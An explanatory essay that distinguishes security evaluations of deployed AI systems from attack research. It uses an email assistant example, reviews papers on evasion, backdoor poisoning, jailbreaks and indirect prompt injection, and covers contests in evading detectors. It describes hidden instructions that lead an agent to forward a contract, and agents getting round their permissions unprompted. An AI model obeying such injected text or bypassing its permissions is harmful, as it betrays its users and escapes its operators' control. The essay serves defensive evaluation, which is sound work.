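# Security evaluation of deployed AI systems, and how it differs from attack research

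## Deployed AI systems and the ways they are attacked

A security evaluation tests how well a particular AI system, as people use it, protects particular things against particular attackers. Attack research mainly produces new or improved attacks, or proofs that an attack is possible. The two are easy to confuse because both involve attacking AI. A reader who confuses them can conclude, without enough evidence, that a product is unsafe because of an attack paper or safe because of a clean test result.

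Most of the attacks come from adversarial machine learning, the field that studies how to exploit the statistical, data-driven workings of machine-learning models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 references on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. They also point out that cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under certain conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, and developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI system is secure therefore mostly has to attack it, or have somebody else attack it, and then interpret the result.

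### A model and the system around it

A user might ask an email assistant to check whether a supplier has sent a revised contract and, if so, to reply that the company will sign on Friday.

The central component is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox or send anything itself, so ordinary software does both. This software fetches the latest messages, filters out suspected phishing, and combines the rest with the user's request and the developer's standing instructions into one long text for the model. The model's output may include a line that requests a tool, such as a mailbox search or a reply. The software then checks whether the assistant has permission for the action, runs a second filter over any outgoing message, and sends it only after the user confirms.

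A deployed AI system is the model together with the software, data, permissions, filters and people around it, as real users encounter it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, use "AI system" in much the same way, for software and hardware in which the AI is one component. They count anything data-driven as AI, even a simple regression, so the phishing filter in an email assistant is an AI component too.

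Because the assistant can take actions, it is also an agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent system as typically consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Larger agent systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

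A change to any part changes the system. Without the confirmation step, the same model could send mail that the user never sees. The model may also differ from the one its developers trained, because they often compress it before release by storing its parameters at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite academic work in which attackers exploited this step, using side effects of the compression to trigger manipulated behaviour that a test of the uncompressed model could well miss.

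### The official vocabulary, and a change of name

US federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" since autumn 2026. An executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), introduced the change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directs every executive agency to switch terms but keeps the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set. An "SI system" in a federal document therefore need not exceed human intelligence, and the term covers both the email assistant and its phishing filter. Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella found some departmental pages that use both terms.

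*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others, 2026) is the newest reference vocabulary for attacks. It updates the 2025 taxonomy of the same title. NIST released this draft, numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. Like the 2025 version, it sorts attacks by the kind of learning system, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

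The draft mainly adds material on agents. In the bulletin announcing it, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and their mitigations, with a new index of attacks on agents beside the general one. The 2025 edition indexed attacks on predictive AI (models that classify or forecast) and generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images), but covered agent security in less than a page. Agents merit the extra attention because a successful attack can make them take actions, such as sending a message from the email assistant, whereas a successful attack on a chatbot only produces text. Since the draft may still change, the 2025 edition remains the settled source for definitions.

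AI systems can also fail without being attacked. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause trouble without an adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA use a separate term, "SI control incident", for cases where an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. Someone has attacked the email assistant if it forwards a contract to an outsider because of an instruction in a stranger's message. It is a control incident if the assistant gets round its permissions and forwards the contract with no such prompting, and this calls for a different kind of test.

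### Five families of attack

Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals into availability (stopping other people from using the system), integrity (making it misperform in the way the attacker wants) and privacy (getting restricted information out of it). For generative AI they add misuse (getting around a developer's restrictions on a model). Most attacks in pursuit of these goals fall into five families.

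An evasion attack changes an input so that a model gives the wrong output. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case from 2013, in which Szegedy and colleagues added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a school bus. The picture still looks like a bus to a person, but the model classified it as an ostrich. An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate such noise by finding which small changes to the input most increase the model's error. An attacker without that knowledge has to submit variations and infer from the model's answers where the boundary between "bus" and "ostrich" lies.

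In **data poisoning**, the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples from which a model learns. The aim may be to make the model worse in general, or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. In a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger was a yellow square. The model read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with the square on it for a speed-limit sign. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs that the finished model receives. Poisoning is old by the standards of the field, with attacks on spam classifiers dating from 2008.

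**Model or data extraction.** An extraction attack gets information out of a model, usually through many queries. The attacker may want to copy the model or recover its training data. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker could reconstruct recognisable images of individuals from a facial-recognition model. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be harmful if the records came from a clinic. It often works because the model's predictions are unusually confident for records it was trained on.

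**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. For example, a model that refuses a direct request for help with a crime might comply if the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. The user is the attacker, and the harm generally falls on someone else.

In **indirect prompt injection**, also called agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a shared document, so that the agent acts against its user. The attack works because a language model takes in its instructions and the content it reads as one text, with no reliable barrier between them. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant, involving the documents it consulted for guidance, that could have leaked private data. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that the institute's researchers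 have demonstrated the risk. The defences it lists include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. This does not change the model, but it limits what a hijacked agent can do.

The 2025 index separates the last two families by the attacker's goals. It lists direct prompt injection, where the attacker types into the system, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, but it does not list indirect prompt injection under misuse.

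All five can reach the email assistant, though by different routes.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | How it could reach the email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | An incoming message | The attacker rewords a phishing message until the filter lets it through |
| Data poisoning | Some training examples | Fake accounts mark spam as genuine, and the filter's next version learns from those marks |
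| Extraction | Questions to the assistant | A customer draws out passages of other customers' mail, if the developer trained on it |
| Jailbreak | The user's own request | A user gets the assistant to write a scam letter that the developer forbids |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text in a message that someone else's assistant will read | A stranger's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the contract |

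The evasion and poisoning attacks in the table target the phishing filter rather than the language model, so a test of the language model would not find them.

Some attacks bypass the machine learning. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the name "torchtriton", the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI. Installation tools fetched the malicious package instead, and it sent usernames, network addresses and the contents of users' files to the attackers. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which could run hostile code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Smith and Ingram, who describe both cases, argue that conventional attacks like these are often more practical than mathematical ones such as the school bus example, provided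 the attacker already has access to the computers involved. Many attackers find that access hard to get. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, which is sensible for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. That boundary is less useful to the owner of the email assistant, who needs to prevent the theft of a contract whichever method the thief uses.

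### Describing an attacker and a result

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how much money and time they have. One threat model for the email assistant might describe a fraudster who wants the contract, knows only the user's address and that an assistant reads the mail, can send messages to that address, and has a week. Another might describe an employee of the developer who can read the filter's source code. The assistant could withstand the fraudster but fail against the employee. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues supplies terms for most of this. Its attacker capabilities include control over training data, the model, inputs at the time of use and source code, as well as query access, which is the ability to send inputs and see answers. It has no separate heading for money or time, although an attack that costs ten dollars is a very different problem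 from one that costs a million.

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access covers the wide range in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that any user has. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. An attacker can also have different levels of access to different parts of a deployed system. If the email assistant's developer built it on a model whose parameters anyone can download, an attacker can study that model in full while knowing nothing about the assistant's filters or permissions.

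The usual measure of a result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved under a stated rule. Suppose testers set 100 goals, each one a particular document that the email assistant must forward to an outside address, and the judge finds that 12 arrived. Then

ASR = goals achieved / goals attempted = 12/100 = 12%.

The judge may be a person, another model or a mechanical check, such as one that tests whether the document reached the address. The figure depends a good deal on the counting rule, for example whether ten tries at the same document count as one attempt or ten.

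Red teaming is when testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The term covers anything from an afternoon of inventive prompts to a campaign of several months with written goals. Only some red teaming amounts to a security evaluation, which has to name the system, the attackers and what is at stake.

All of this work can reach the public under much the same headline, that someone has broken an AI. The attacker may have had white-box access to a model on a laboratory machine, with no filters, permission checks or users, or may have taken a contract from a working mailbox. What can we conclude from a reported attack about the security of the AI systems people use?

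## What makes a test a security evaluation

A test's name is a poor guide to whether it is a security evaluation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes automated red teaming as a way to deliver "efficient and adaptive security evaluations", as if attacking a system and evaluating it were the same activity. Two older fields use the term "security evaluation" more narrowly. Machine-learning researchers defined it when they were studying attacks on spam filters and fingerprint readers, and computer-security specialists have long evaluated products and networks.

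### Measuring a classifier against a modelled attacker

A developer normally tests a spam filter on mail held back from training. This test assumes that future mail will resemble past mail, but spammers have an incentive to change what they send. In 2006 they began putting their text into images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers added software that reads text in images, and spammers added noise to the images to defeat it. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) use this example to argue that designers should simulate an attacker's next moves before release instead of waiting for them.

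*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), first published in a journal in April 2014, reviewed earlier research on attacks against classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It found that most studies covered one attack on one classifier in one application, using a procedure designed for that case. These studies aimed to reveal a new vulnerability or to test a system against a known attack, and a designer with a different classifier could not readily reuse their procedures. The paper offered a general framework that could be applied to different classifiers and applications.

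Under this framework, the tester first describes the attacker's goal, such as getting as much spam as possible past a filter. The tester then states what the attacker knows about the training data, the features the classifier looks at, the learning method, the classifier's parameters and its answers to queries. Next, the tester defines the attacker's capability, meaning which data the attacker can change and by how much. Assuming the attacker acts rationally, the tester can then work out the attacker's strategy, the manipulation that best serves the goal within those limits.

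In the spam experiment, the attacker knows the filter completely and can add or disguise up to *n*max words in each message. The filter gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words present:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word *i* appears in the message and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the word's weight, and w₀ is a constant. The filter passes a message as genuine if g(x) is below zero. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to work through words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, disguising those with positive weights and adding those with negative weights until the allowance runs out. Suppose "pills" weighs 3, "free" weighs 2, "meeting" weighs −2.5 and w₀ is −1. A message containing "pills" and "free" scores 4, so the filter blocks it. Disguising "pills" lowers the score to 1, and the filter still blocks the message.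 Adding "meeting" lowers the score to −1.5, and the message gets through.

Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters, one for each combination of two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes, on 10,000 emails from a public collection. They then attacked the filters using the spam among the next 10,000 emails. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. Changing between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the filter, got every spam message through. With fewer changes, the filters got worse at very different rates, and a logistic-regression filter with a vocabulary of 20,000 words clearly beat the rest throughout that range. A designer who looked only at accuracy without an attack would have had no reason to choose that filter.

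A security evaluation curve plots a system's performance against attack strength. An ordinary accuracy test measures only the point at strength zero, which can be misleading. In an example from the same paper, an intrusion detector learns what normal network traffic looks like, and an attacker slips malicious samples into the training data. Of two settings for the detector, one did slightly better with no attack but fell behind once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The other hardly declined until the attacker's share passed 30%.

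A third experiment tested the common belief that an impostor must fake both face and fingerprint to fool a system that checks both. At a threshold where the system wrongly accepted one impostor in a thousand, a perfect copy of the victim's face alone raised the false acceptance rate to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone raised it to about 70%. Biggio and colleagues assumed perfect copies to avoid making fakes, and conceded that the assumption may be too pessimistic.

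All three experiments used recorded data. The researchers altered the numbers that represent an email or a network packet, and never had to get a real message past a working mail server. They acknowledge that their results depend on the data and that the framework gives only high-level guidance on simulating attacks in a particular application. In the chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues add that anticipating an attacker does not account for what is unknown about the attacker or what changes. Their work describes an attacker and provides a scale of attack strength, but it tests classifiers at the design stage, not as part of a product.

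### Products, claims and permission to attack

Outside AI, security evaluators start from the product. The Common Criteria (2022) are a standard for evaluating hardware and software. Government agencies from twelve countries hold the standard jointly with the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Each evaluation covers a defined Target of Evaluation, which is a product or part of one. A document called the Security Target sets out the target's security requirements, and evaluators assess the product against them, according to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides from an evaluation laboratory.

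The standard defines an asset as something the target's owner presumably values. "Attack potential" measures the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability. It depends on the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and on circumstances such as how long the opportunity lasts. Evaluators can use it to grade attackers, so they can report that a product resists attackers up to a certain level, which is more informative than reporting that it is secure.

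The introduction to the Common Criteria warns that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties examined and the methods used, and that a poor choice of either can make the result meaningless. This warning applies well beyond certified products. A certificate for the email assistant's encryption, for example, would be no evidence about how it handles hidden instructions. The standard also leaves out administrative measures that have no direct link to the technology, such as organisational and personnel controls. An AI evaluation often cannot leave out such measures. The email assistant, for instance, depends on the user reading each message before confirming it. These definitions date from 2022, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a newer edition of the standard's first part.

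Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission, using the methods a real attacker would use. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) lists penetration testing among the techniques for confirming that a suspected vulnerability exists. It describes four stages (planning, discovery, attack and reporting), with testers returning from attack to discovery when a successful attack gives them access to more of the system. Before a test starts, the organisation sets "rules of engagement", which a bulletin on the guide (NIST, 2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints on how testers carry out the test.

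Scarfone and colleagues treat penetration testing as one technique for carrying out a security assessment, which determines how effectively a system, procedure or person meets specific security objectives. They advise organisations to combine techniques because none gives a comprehensive picture alone.

### A working definition

These traditions suggest a stricter definition of security evaluation for deployed AI systems, though it is a proposal and not an agreed standard. A test qualifies if it meets five conditions:

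1. The testers identify the target and its configuration.
2. They state the assets, what they are allowed to do, and what counts as a breach.
3. They state a threat model.
4. They record how much effort the attack took.
5. The result supports a judgement on how well the target protects the assets, even if every attack fails.

Without an identified target, nobody can tell what the result applies to. If testers attack the email assistant with its confirmation step in place and the developer removes the step a month later, the result may no longer apply. Less visible settings matter too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer's standing instructions and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, as part of a system's configuration. Testers can use a duplicate of the system that customers use if its configuration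 matches. Scarfone and colleagues list testing on duplicates as a way to avoid disrupting live systems.

Testers who don't state which assets are at stake can count anything as a success. One team might count a rude reply from the email assistant, while another counts only a stolen contract, and both would report that the assistant had failed. Precise wording doesn't solve this, because a precise definition can still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that someone could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The rules for the testers also matter. If the owner forbids them to send mail from outside addresses, the owner learns nothing from their failure to hijack the assistant by email.

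If a test has no threat model, readers may conclude that a system is secure without knowing which attackers it is secure against. For example, the fingerprint result above is much more alarming if impostors can make near-perfect copies.

The effort spent on an attack matters most when the attack fails. A team that spent an afternoon trying to get the contract out of the email assistant and a team that spent three months could both truthfully report that they failed. Effort also matters when an attack succeeds, because attacks that take little effort are the more urgent problem. The strength of an attack, as plotted on a security evaluation curve, is only part of the effort. Changing 40 words in a message may take a spammer no effort, while learning the filter's weights could take weeks.

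Evaluators differ most clearly from attack researchers in having to learn something from failed attacks. A researcher will usually improve or abandon an attack that fails, but an evaluator has to report the failure as a finding, which takes planning. The attempts need to resemble what the attacker in the threat model would try, and the evaluators need some idea of why the attempts failed. To help find out, they can switch off a defence and repeat the attack. If the attack still fails, the defence may not have caused the original failure.

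Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people confuse here. The descriptive claim is that none of the 100 attacks obtained the contract, and it is the only one of the three that the number of failed attacks settles. The inferential claim is that attackers of this kind would rarely obtain it, which extends the result to attacks nobody ran. The evaluative claim is that the assistant protects contracts well enough, which also depends on whether the test measured the right thing and how much loss the owner can accept.

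### Borderline cases

Most real tests meet some of these conditions and miss others, and a test that falls outside the definition may still be excellent work.

Suppose researchers download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain, and publish a new jailbreak that succeeds against it 80% of the time. This is attack research. The paper may identify the model exactly, describe a white-box attacker and report the computing cost, so it can meet several of the conditions for a security evaluation. But its finding is about the jailbreak and doesn't involve an owner, asset or surrounding system. If the jailbreak had failed, the researchers would have tried another one instead of concluding that the model was well protected. The same attack could become part of an evaluation if a company that uses the model ran it against its own product, including its filters.

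A penetration test of the web application around a model can be a security evaluation of an AI system even if nobody sends the model a prompt, because a thief who steals the user's login gets the contract without using the model. If the testers name the application, the mailbox and the attacker, and record what they tried, they have evaluated part of the deployed system, but their result doesn't support any claim about prompt injection. The Common Criteria have a procedure for dividing work this way. Evaluators of a composite product, which consists of an already evaluated base and something built on it, receive a report on the attack paths and tests that the base's evaluators considered. They still have to evaluate the combination, and so does anyone who puts a tested model into a tested application.

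A single bug-bounty report is not a security evaluation. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. A report may describe a working attack on a valuable asset in a live system, which is enough to show that the system fails against somebody who knows that attack. But people file reports only when their attacks work. Nobody knows how many others tried, for how long, or with what skill, so a month without reports is very weak evidence of security. A company could get an evaluation from the same kind of programme if it invited 20 testers, told them what to target and logged their hours.

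Red teaming for offensive content is harder to classify, because the answer depends on the assets and the attacker. If testers want to know how often a chatbot insults ordinary users, they are evaluating safety or quality, because nobody is attacking. If a children's charity runs the chatbot and expects pranksters to provoke it into abusing other visitors, the exercise can qualify as a security evaluation, because there is an attacker and something to protect. The Common Criteria don't require an attacker, since they apply to risks from human activity "malicious or otherwise" and to risks from non-human causes. Requiring one is still useful in practice, because testers then know whose behaviour to imitate.

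A robustness score, such as the accuracy an image classifier keeps when an attacker may alter each picture slightly, measures a component, because there is no product around the model. The spam curves also measure a component, even though Biggio and colleagues called their work security evaluation. They had good reason to, since they specified the attacker and the strength of the attack more carefully than many later tests of whole products did. Whether such a score carries over to a product depends on what the product lets an attacker do. The spam result assumes that the attacker knows every weight in the filter and that nothing else examines the mail.

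A documentation audit, in which an auditor reads design documents, policies and lists of permissions, falls outside the definition because it is not a test. Scarfone and colleagues define testing as exercising something under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. They class documentation review as examination, another part of a security assessment. An audit can find serious problems, such as the email assistant having permission to write to any address, but it cannot show whether the check on that permission works.

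### Protecting a system and attacking with one

Some of the most prominent security tests of AI instead measure how well a model can attack other systems. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI deliberately planted no route into it.

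*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives details from the technical report. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The models started on a machine with network access but no login for the simulated company's systems. They had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

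In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra was the attacker and a fictional company's secrets were the target. The test was therefore not a security evaluation of the model, even though AISI's testers named their target, set a precise goal, described the starting position and recorded the effort. The result is strong evidence that the model can break into a fairly well-defended network, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an email assistant built on the same model would obey an instruction hidden in a stranger's message.

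Capability tests and security evaluations treat safeguards differently. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and notes that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are engaged. Switching them off is right for a capability test, which is meant to find out how much the model can do. It would be a serious error in a security evaluation of the public product, because the safeguards are part of the target.

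One could also read the exercise as a security evaluation of Zero Energy, with the models as attackers. It would then be a poor guide to real networks, for reasons AISI gives in its caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff and no one to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The designers intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. Zorz adds that, unlike most companies' networks, the range had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. None of this weakens the capability finding much, although the router mistake made the task easier than AISI had planned.

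OpenAI's own tests measure both what a model can do to others and how well it resists misuse by its own users. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Its cyber jailbreak tests measure resistance to misuse. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate is evidence about protection, but it is only one part of a security evaluation. The owner of a product would also need to know who the simulated attackers were, how hard they tried, and how the monitoring around the model would have handled the other 8.5%.

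The two kinds of test inform each other. A capability result helps show how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, because a jailbroken model that can break into companies is more dangerous than one that cannot. It also affects threat models. If a $168 run can do work that used to take a skilled team, evaluators of any networked product have to assume that attackers with small budgets are more capable than before.

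### Room for exploration

The definition may be too strict, because testers who must state the assets and the attackers in advance may find only the problems they already expected. Much red teaming is exploratory. Testers try out a new system and find failures that nobody had thought to list, sometimes without measuring anything. Chouldechova and colleagues note that AI red teaming has traditionally gathered qualitative information about vulnerabilities and effective lines of attack, and has only recently been used to produce numbers. Srivastava and colleagues cite a similar lesson from a team that red-teamed 100 generative AI products, which found that red teaming differs fundamentally from benchmarking.

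This is a good argument for exploration, but a weaker one for calling it security evaluation. An exploratory team that gets the contract out of the email assistant has shown that the assistant can fail, which may be reason enough to delay a release. But if the team finds nothing, it cannot say how well the assistant protects the contract, or against whom, and a manager who reads "security evaluation" at the top of the report is likely to think the team can.

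The conditions also restrict testers less than the objection suggests. They specify what the testers protect and which attacker they imitate, but let them choose how to attack. AISI gave its models one narrow goal and recorded the cost, and the models still exploited a router fault that was not part of the test's design.

Exploration can also supply repeatable checks for later evaluations. OpenAI, for example, tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Passing shows that a model resists those particular jailbreaks, but does not show how it would fare against an attacker who adapts to its new defences.

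The objection is partly right, because a list of assets drawn up before anyone has used a system will sometimes omit the most important one, and testers who keep strictly to the list will miss it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by exploring the system before they write the list, or by reserving some time for attacks on assets not on the list and reporting those results separately. Exploratory testers can meet much of the definition with little extra work by recording the version they attacked, their goal, what they tried and how many hours they spent.

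## What an attack paper shows and what it leaves open

An attack paper shows that some attack works. An evaluation has to support a claim about everything a certain kind of attacker could do. Let S be a system, such as the email assistant, and let A be the set of all attacks open to a particular attacker with a particular budget. The attack paper shows that

there is an attack *a* in A that succeeds against S.

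The assistant's owner wants to know whether

every attack *a* in A fails against S.

A single working attack proves the first statement and refutes the second. No number of failed attacks can prove the second, because the next attack might work. An evaluator who finds no working attack therefore has only evidence for the second statement, and that evidence is only as good as the tests' coverage of A. Owners usually settle for a weaker claim, for example that attacks in A rarely succeed or cost more than the contract is worth, but this is still a claim about all of A.

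How much an attack paper proves depends on what its attacker knows and can do. The attacker who beat the spam filters knew every weight. An attacker with the same knowledge who can change more words will also succeed, since that attacker can do everything the first one could. The result doesn't show whether a spammer who has never seen the weights would succeed. A successful attack is therefore most alarming when the attacker is weak. If an attacker with full knowledge really has no attack that works, a less informed attacker who can make the same changes has none either.

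The difference also affects how researchers and evaluators work. Researchers can pick a target that is convenient to study, often an open model and a public dataset, while evaluators have to test the system its owner runs. A researcher who gets the contract out of the assistant with a ten-year-old trick has little to publish, but an evaluator should try the old tricks first, since real attackers will. Researchers can leave out their failed attempts and the effort an attack took, because neither changes whether the attack is possible, but an owner deciding whether to pay for a defence needs to know both.

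### What four conferences published

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed what security researchers had been studying. The gradient in the title is the calculation used in white-box attacks like the school-bus one.

The team selected 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the 1,549 that the four leading computer-security conferences published between 2019 and 2021. Sixty-four focused on attacks and 24 on defences. Seventy-eight considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks, although companies also use simpler methods such as decision trees, some of which have no gradients to compute. Most of the 88 papers (63%) experimented on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attacks happen daily.

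Nearly 80% of the papers tested a single model with no system around it. Only about a fifth experimented on anything deployed in the real world, even counting very popular image-recognition models as deployed. None attacked a system whose output is hidden from outsiders, as a company's intrusion detector usually is.

Just over half of the 88 papers measured cost in some way, and 27% did not mention it. Attack papers that measured it typically counted queries. No paper counted working time, and three gave a cost in money. One of these listed prices for the projectors it used to fool an object detector, some of which sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two found that their queries would cost a few dollars.

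Apruzzese and colleagues consider each of these papers correct on its own, but see a problem in what the papers as a whole leave out. They also found good exceptions, such as a paper on a traffic-analysis system called FlowLens, which began with attackers who did not know the system existed and reported that these attackers failed. The survey covers only security conferences, and its last papers date from 2021, before chatbots and agents were in wide use.

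### How attackers got past real detectors

The same paper describes several real systems and contests that show why so many results on isolated models are hard to apply. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automation, to block attackers who send many queries in a short time to learn how the system responds. The second checks whether an account obtained its access legitimately, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting far faster than ordinary users do. Only the last layer examines the content itself, and its classifiers are the ones researchers typically attack. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same post.

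To find out whether criminals used gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then obtained records from a security company whose detector compares screenshots of web pages with the look of well-known sites. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated, or were suspected of imitating, the 40 most targeted sites. It gave 9,174 of them an uncertain score that required review by a human analyst. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

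The 100 pages used simple tricks. The phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several of these. Phishers have used such methods for decades against software that reads text in images.

The researchers concede that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because they can't tell from a page how its maker produced it. Analysts also saw only pages with uncertain scores, so they would have missed a really successful adversarial example, which the detector would have confidently labeled "harmless". The study is good evidence that crude methods often work well enough to cause problems for a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody was using sophisticated ones.

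A 2021 contest shows more clearly how much effort an attack takes. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages got past seven detectors but still looked the same on screen. They could see the detectors' scores. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked those teams by how many queries they had used.

| Place | Queries | What is known of the work |
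| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 320 | Two specialists from the security firm Kaspersky, relying on domain expertise; finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | One person, relying on domain expertise; finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human effort |

The winners' attack used 47% fewer queries than the one in third place, but it may have taken far more time. Two people over 42 days could have spent up to 84 person-days, compared with 12, which is a factor of seven (the paper reports eight). That is an upper limit, since nobody logged the hours and the winners did not submit anything until day 31. They could also see on a public leaderboard how few queries they needed to beat. A criminal would have no leaderboard and might well have preferred the fourth team's method.

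Expertise also decided a malware contest in 2020. The winning defence stopped 77% of the malicious programs that contestants submitted, and included a layer meant to catch attackers who learn by querying. The winning attackers beat it and every other detector with a simple, known way of packaging one program inside another. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, attributed such choices to cost. He argued that calculating an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that can produce many different attacks without recognisable traces.

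### An attack on hospital records

Hospitals let staff open almost any patient's record, because in an emergency a doctor can't wait for permission. Software then searches the access logs for suspicious entries. *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a staff member could fool this software. The attacker makes "covering accesses", opening additional records to make the forbidden access look like part of a normal pattern. The attack worked on a year of logs from a major hospital, and an attack designed against one detection method also worked against another.

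Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examined what a doctor or nurse would need to carry out the attack. One requirement is white-box access to the detector, which IT staff would normally control. Xu and colleagues had already argued that attackers can infer a model's internals from its outputs, but a nurse has no obvious way of querying the detector. Asking for access would look suspicious, and so would the many queries that followed.

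The attacker also needs to know who else opened which records. With the complete log, the attack succeeded for 77% of target accesses and 100% of covering accesses. With 30% of the log, the figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even 30% is a great deal to know. An average week in the data contained 82,498 accesses, and a doctor sees about 20 patients a day, so Eykholt and colleagues compare

0.30 × 82,498 ≈ 24,749 accesses needed

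with

20 × 7 = 140 accesses observed by a doctor who works all week.

The attacker would have to work out the remaining 24,609 (the paper prints 24,649), and do so correctly, because the experiments assumed that the attacker's partial information was accurate. The people who could plausibly have both the detector and the logs are technical staff, who would have little use for the attack because they could bypass the detector altogether.

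The comparison is rough, since a doctor may open a patient's record several times and can watch colleagues do the same. Even if each visit produced ten entries, though, the doctor would see less than 6% of what the attack requires. The objection about white-box access is weaker, because the attacker might be able to practise on a homemade detector if the attack carries over to others.

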